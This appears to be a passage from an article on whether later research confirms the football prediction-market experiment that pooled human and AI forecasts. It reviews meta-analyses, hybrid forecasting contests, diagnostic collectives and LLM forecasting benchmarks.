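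A strategy market would also be harder to settle than the football markets, which could each pay out within minutes, once the team had run or passed. If P&G used a market to help decide whether to launch a cosmetics range and then decided against it, there would be no sales figures to settle the bets. The company could cancel the bets and return the money, but traders would then have little reason to research ideas they expected it to reject. Those ideas are the unusual proposals that Malone hopes a larger group would uncover.

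## Has later research borne the result out?

The broadest test of the idea behind the football experiment came from Malone's own research center. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Contrary to the football result, people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Malone called this "our most surprising finding" in *When humans and AI work best together*, an MIT Sloan article about the research.

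Vaccaro and colleagues began with 5,126 papers and kept 74. Each had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together, the same comparison that Nagar and Malone made. Vaccaro and colleagues say a combination shows human–AI synergy if it beats both the people alone and the AI alone, and human augmentation if it beats the people, whether or not it beats the AI. Nagar and Malone's football markets showed synergy.

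The experiments measured performance in different units, so the researchers converted every comparison to Hedges' g. This is the difference between the combination's average score and the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points below the baseline on average. The 106 experiments produced 370 effect sizes because many had several conditions.

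| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where the people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |

The last figure may be too high, because the researchers found signs that journals favour experiments in which AI helps people. They found no sign that journals favour experiments that show synergy.

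Two of the tasks show the pattern clearly because the same experimenters ran both, using the same interface and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time in each. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to always accept its answer. On bird photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

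The football result is not typical of these later findings. The agents had a better Brier score than the people, and choosing between a run and a pass is a decision task, a type on which combinations lost on average (g = −0.27). Yet the mixture beat both. The findings are compatible because the effects varied enormously between experiments, and sampling error accounts for almost none of that variation.

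### Advice and pooling

One possible reason for the difference is who made the final decision. In more than 95 percent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made it after receiving input from the AI. In the football experiment, the forecast was a market price, so a trader who distrusted the programs could move the forecast but could not overrule them. The meta-analysis did not test this explanation. The human traders also had a video that the programs couldn't use, which may matter just as much.

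"When combinations of humans and AI are useful", a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, argues that researchers should look for better ways to divide the work. In its account, synergy requires people to be better at some parts of a task, AI to be better at others, and a process that gives each part to the right one. Only three of the experiments assigned the parts in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative. The paper also points to creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, where the average effect was 0.19 but not clearly different from zero. Malone told MIT Sloan that the challenge is less to divide up subtasks than to redesign the whole process, which is close to his argument in *Superminds*.

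In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the difference between advising and pooling more directly, by comparing AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If the two agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure by recombining judgments from ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and criminal rearrest. The procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

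The gain came from cases in which the person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, people who received its advice switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time, while the independent tiebreaker sided with it 71 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people did better, rejecting its answer 80 percent of the time against the tiebreaker's 47 percent. But disagreements in which the AI was right were more common, making up 21 percent of all cases, compared with 13 percent for those in which it was wrong. The tiebreaker therefore gained about 7.8 percentage points on the first group and lost about 4.3 on the second.

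The procedure is in effect a majority vote among two people and one machine, so part of its advantage may come from having a second person rather than from keeping the judgments separate. The vote also won't necessarily be more accurate than its best member, especially when one side has almost nothing to contribute. In one of the datasets, on deceptive hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent. If all three voters' errors were independent, the majority would be right only about 70 percent of the time. On a set of book reviews, where people scored 88 percent and the AI 84, the same calculation gives 95 percent, better than either. Real errors overlap, so the actual gain would be smaller.

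### Pooled forecasts and diagnoses

The closest successor to the football experiment was a much larger contest that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from April to November 2019. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one entry, a system called SAGE. SAGE had 547 online participants, and the organizers ran a separate control group of 538 on a different platform without machine forecasts. Both groups answered 398 forecasting questions on subjects such as elections, disease outbreaks and oil prices.

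SAGE used statistical models that extrapolate from past data. Some participants saw a model's forecast before making their own, and the system then combined the human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records. The best version had a Brier score of 0.3065, about 10 percent better than the control group's best, 0.3398. (These scores are not comparable with the football ones, because this version of the measure runs from 0 to 2.)

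Only a small part of that lead came from adding machine forecasts to the pool. SAGE's best method used forecasts from both its own participants and the control group, so it had about twice as many human forecasters as the control group alone. Benjamin and colleagues found that a better way of combining the control group's forecasts accounted for 31 percent of the lead. Adding SAGE's own participants brought the total to 97 percent, and adding the machine forecasts last supplied the remaining 3 percent.

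On questions where the strongest model was available, the combined forecasts of people who had seen machine forecasts were 6 percent better than those of people who had not. Adding the machine forecasts to the pool improved accuracy by another 2 to 3 percent. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own. The models helped most when few people had answered a question, which suggests that they were mainly useful for letting the same number of people cover more questions.

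SAGE's models and people did well on different questions. The correlation between the scores of the best model and the best human-only combination was 0.3, so averaging their forecasts should have left room for a larger gain. One obstacle was that the models occasionally made very bad forecasts, often because of faulty data.

Research on medical diagnosis has produced a result much more like the football one. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research that compared medical professionals with five leading language models on more than 2,100 written case descriptions. The researchers used more than 40,000 diagnoses to simulate groups of people, groups of models and mixed groups. Groups of models outperformed 85 percent of individual diagnosticians, but mixed groups did best. Adding even one model to a group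 of people, or one person to a group of models, improved the results substantially.

Here, as in the football experiment, the mixture won although the machines were generally stronger. The researchers attribute this to people and models making systematically different errors, so that a person often knew the answer when the models failed. MIT Sloan also lists diagnosis among the areas where AI alone has sometimes beaten the combination, so the subject matter alone does not determine the outcome. Nobody in the simulated groups examined a patient, and the researchers caution that the results may not carry over to a clinic.

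### Forecasting by language models

A new version of the experiment would use far better machine forecasters than Nagar and Malone's agents. Since 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute has compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, on a benchmark called ForecastBench. In October 2025, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

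AI systems caught up slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, and others, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Market questions had been harder for AI. In the spring, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' Brier score on them at about 0.039, against 0.059 for the best AI. By July, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on those questions too.

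Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own firm, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, and that the institute extrapolates from those forecasts to compare the superforecasters with systems answering newer questions. The firm has an obvious interest in the matter, but the institute itself acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

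A live contest avoids this problem and gives nearly the same result. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. To score the bots, it divides the probability they gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for summer 2026, a gap of about a quarter of one percent and far too small to be statistically significant. People still took the top four individual places.

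In the same contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of ten, so adding forecasters does not always help. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a weaker forecaster can add more than a stronger one if its errors are unrelated to those of the rest of the group. The extra bots were weaker, and their errors were evidently not different enough to make up for that.

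### What people still add

Nagar and Malone argued for including people partly because people could use information that machines could not read, but machines can now read much of it. Language models read news reports, and the Cassi system writes its own search queries and filters the results for relevance. Some models also take in images and video, so someone could now show a program the formation before play 29, where the people had their greatest advantage over the agents. People still have an advantage when nobody has recorded what they know, for example when a sales manager has heard privately that a customer is about to cancel an order.

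People and machines can make different errors even with the same information. The doctors in the Max Planck research read the same case descriptions as the models and still improved on them.

A later study of new ventures did not bear the result out. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked 346 managers, three trained investors and a range of language models to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The people and models had the same information and made their predictions while fundraising was still under way. The researchers measured how closely each predicted ranking matched the real one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. People scored between 0.04 and 0.45. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, and no mixed team of people and models beat it.

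The best human forecaster put about 60 percent of the pairs of projects in the right order, compared with 79 percent for the best model. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody could have known beforehand which model would turn out best, and 30 projects is a small sample. But a gap that large leaves little room for people to help.

Market prices are a stronger form of human forecast, and the evidence is more favourable to combining them with machine forecasts. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) took 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from another source, about 90 percent of them from a prediction market or a forecasting crowd. They added forecasts from four openly available language models, which could not search for news. The best model's Brier score was 25 percent worse than that of the existing forecasts, but combining the two improved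 on the existing forecasts by 3.35 percent.

Their mathematics shows how a worse forecaster can help. Let p be the existing forecast, q the model's forecast and y the outcome (1 or 0). The existing forecast's error is e = p − y, and the disagreement between the two forecasts is d = q − p. Moving a fraction λ of the way from p to q gives a new forecast, p + λd. Its Brier score is the average of (e + λd)², which equals the old score plus 2λM + λ²A, where M is the average of d × e and A is the average of d². The best choice of λ is −M/A, which lowers the score by M²/A.

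Adding the model therefore helps if it tends to be lower than the existing forecast when that forecast is too high, and higher when it is too low. The model's accuracy alone does not determine this. Suppose the two forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, so that A is 0.04, and suppose M is −0.008. The best combination then moves a fifth of the way toward the model and improves the Brier score by 0.0016. That gain is small, and much smaller than the 0.022 by which the football markets improved on the agents.

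The models helped more where fewer people had traded or forecast. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a large crowd may already have most of the information that a model could supply. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports that mixing a model's forecast with the market price also improved accuracy in a narrow type of market, where people bet on whether particular words will come up in a company's earnings call.

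Results from ForecastBench look less encouraging. On its market questions, entrants receive the current market price before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 527 entrants, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 had done worse than if they had copied the price, and that none had reliably beaten it.

Whether the models saw the existing forecast may explain part of the difference. In their main test, Tiwari and colleagues hid it from the models and used past questions to set each model's weight. When they showed the models the forecast first, the potential gain from combining fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. Nagar and Malone's agents also used an existing forecast, the market price, when they traded, so they may have added less to the hybrid markets than they could have.
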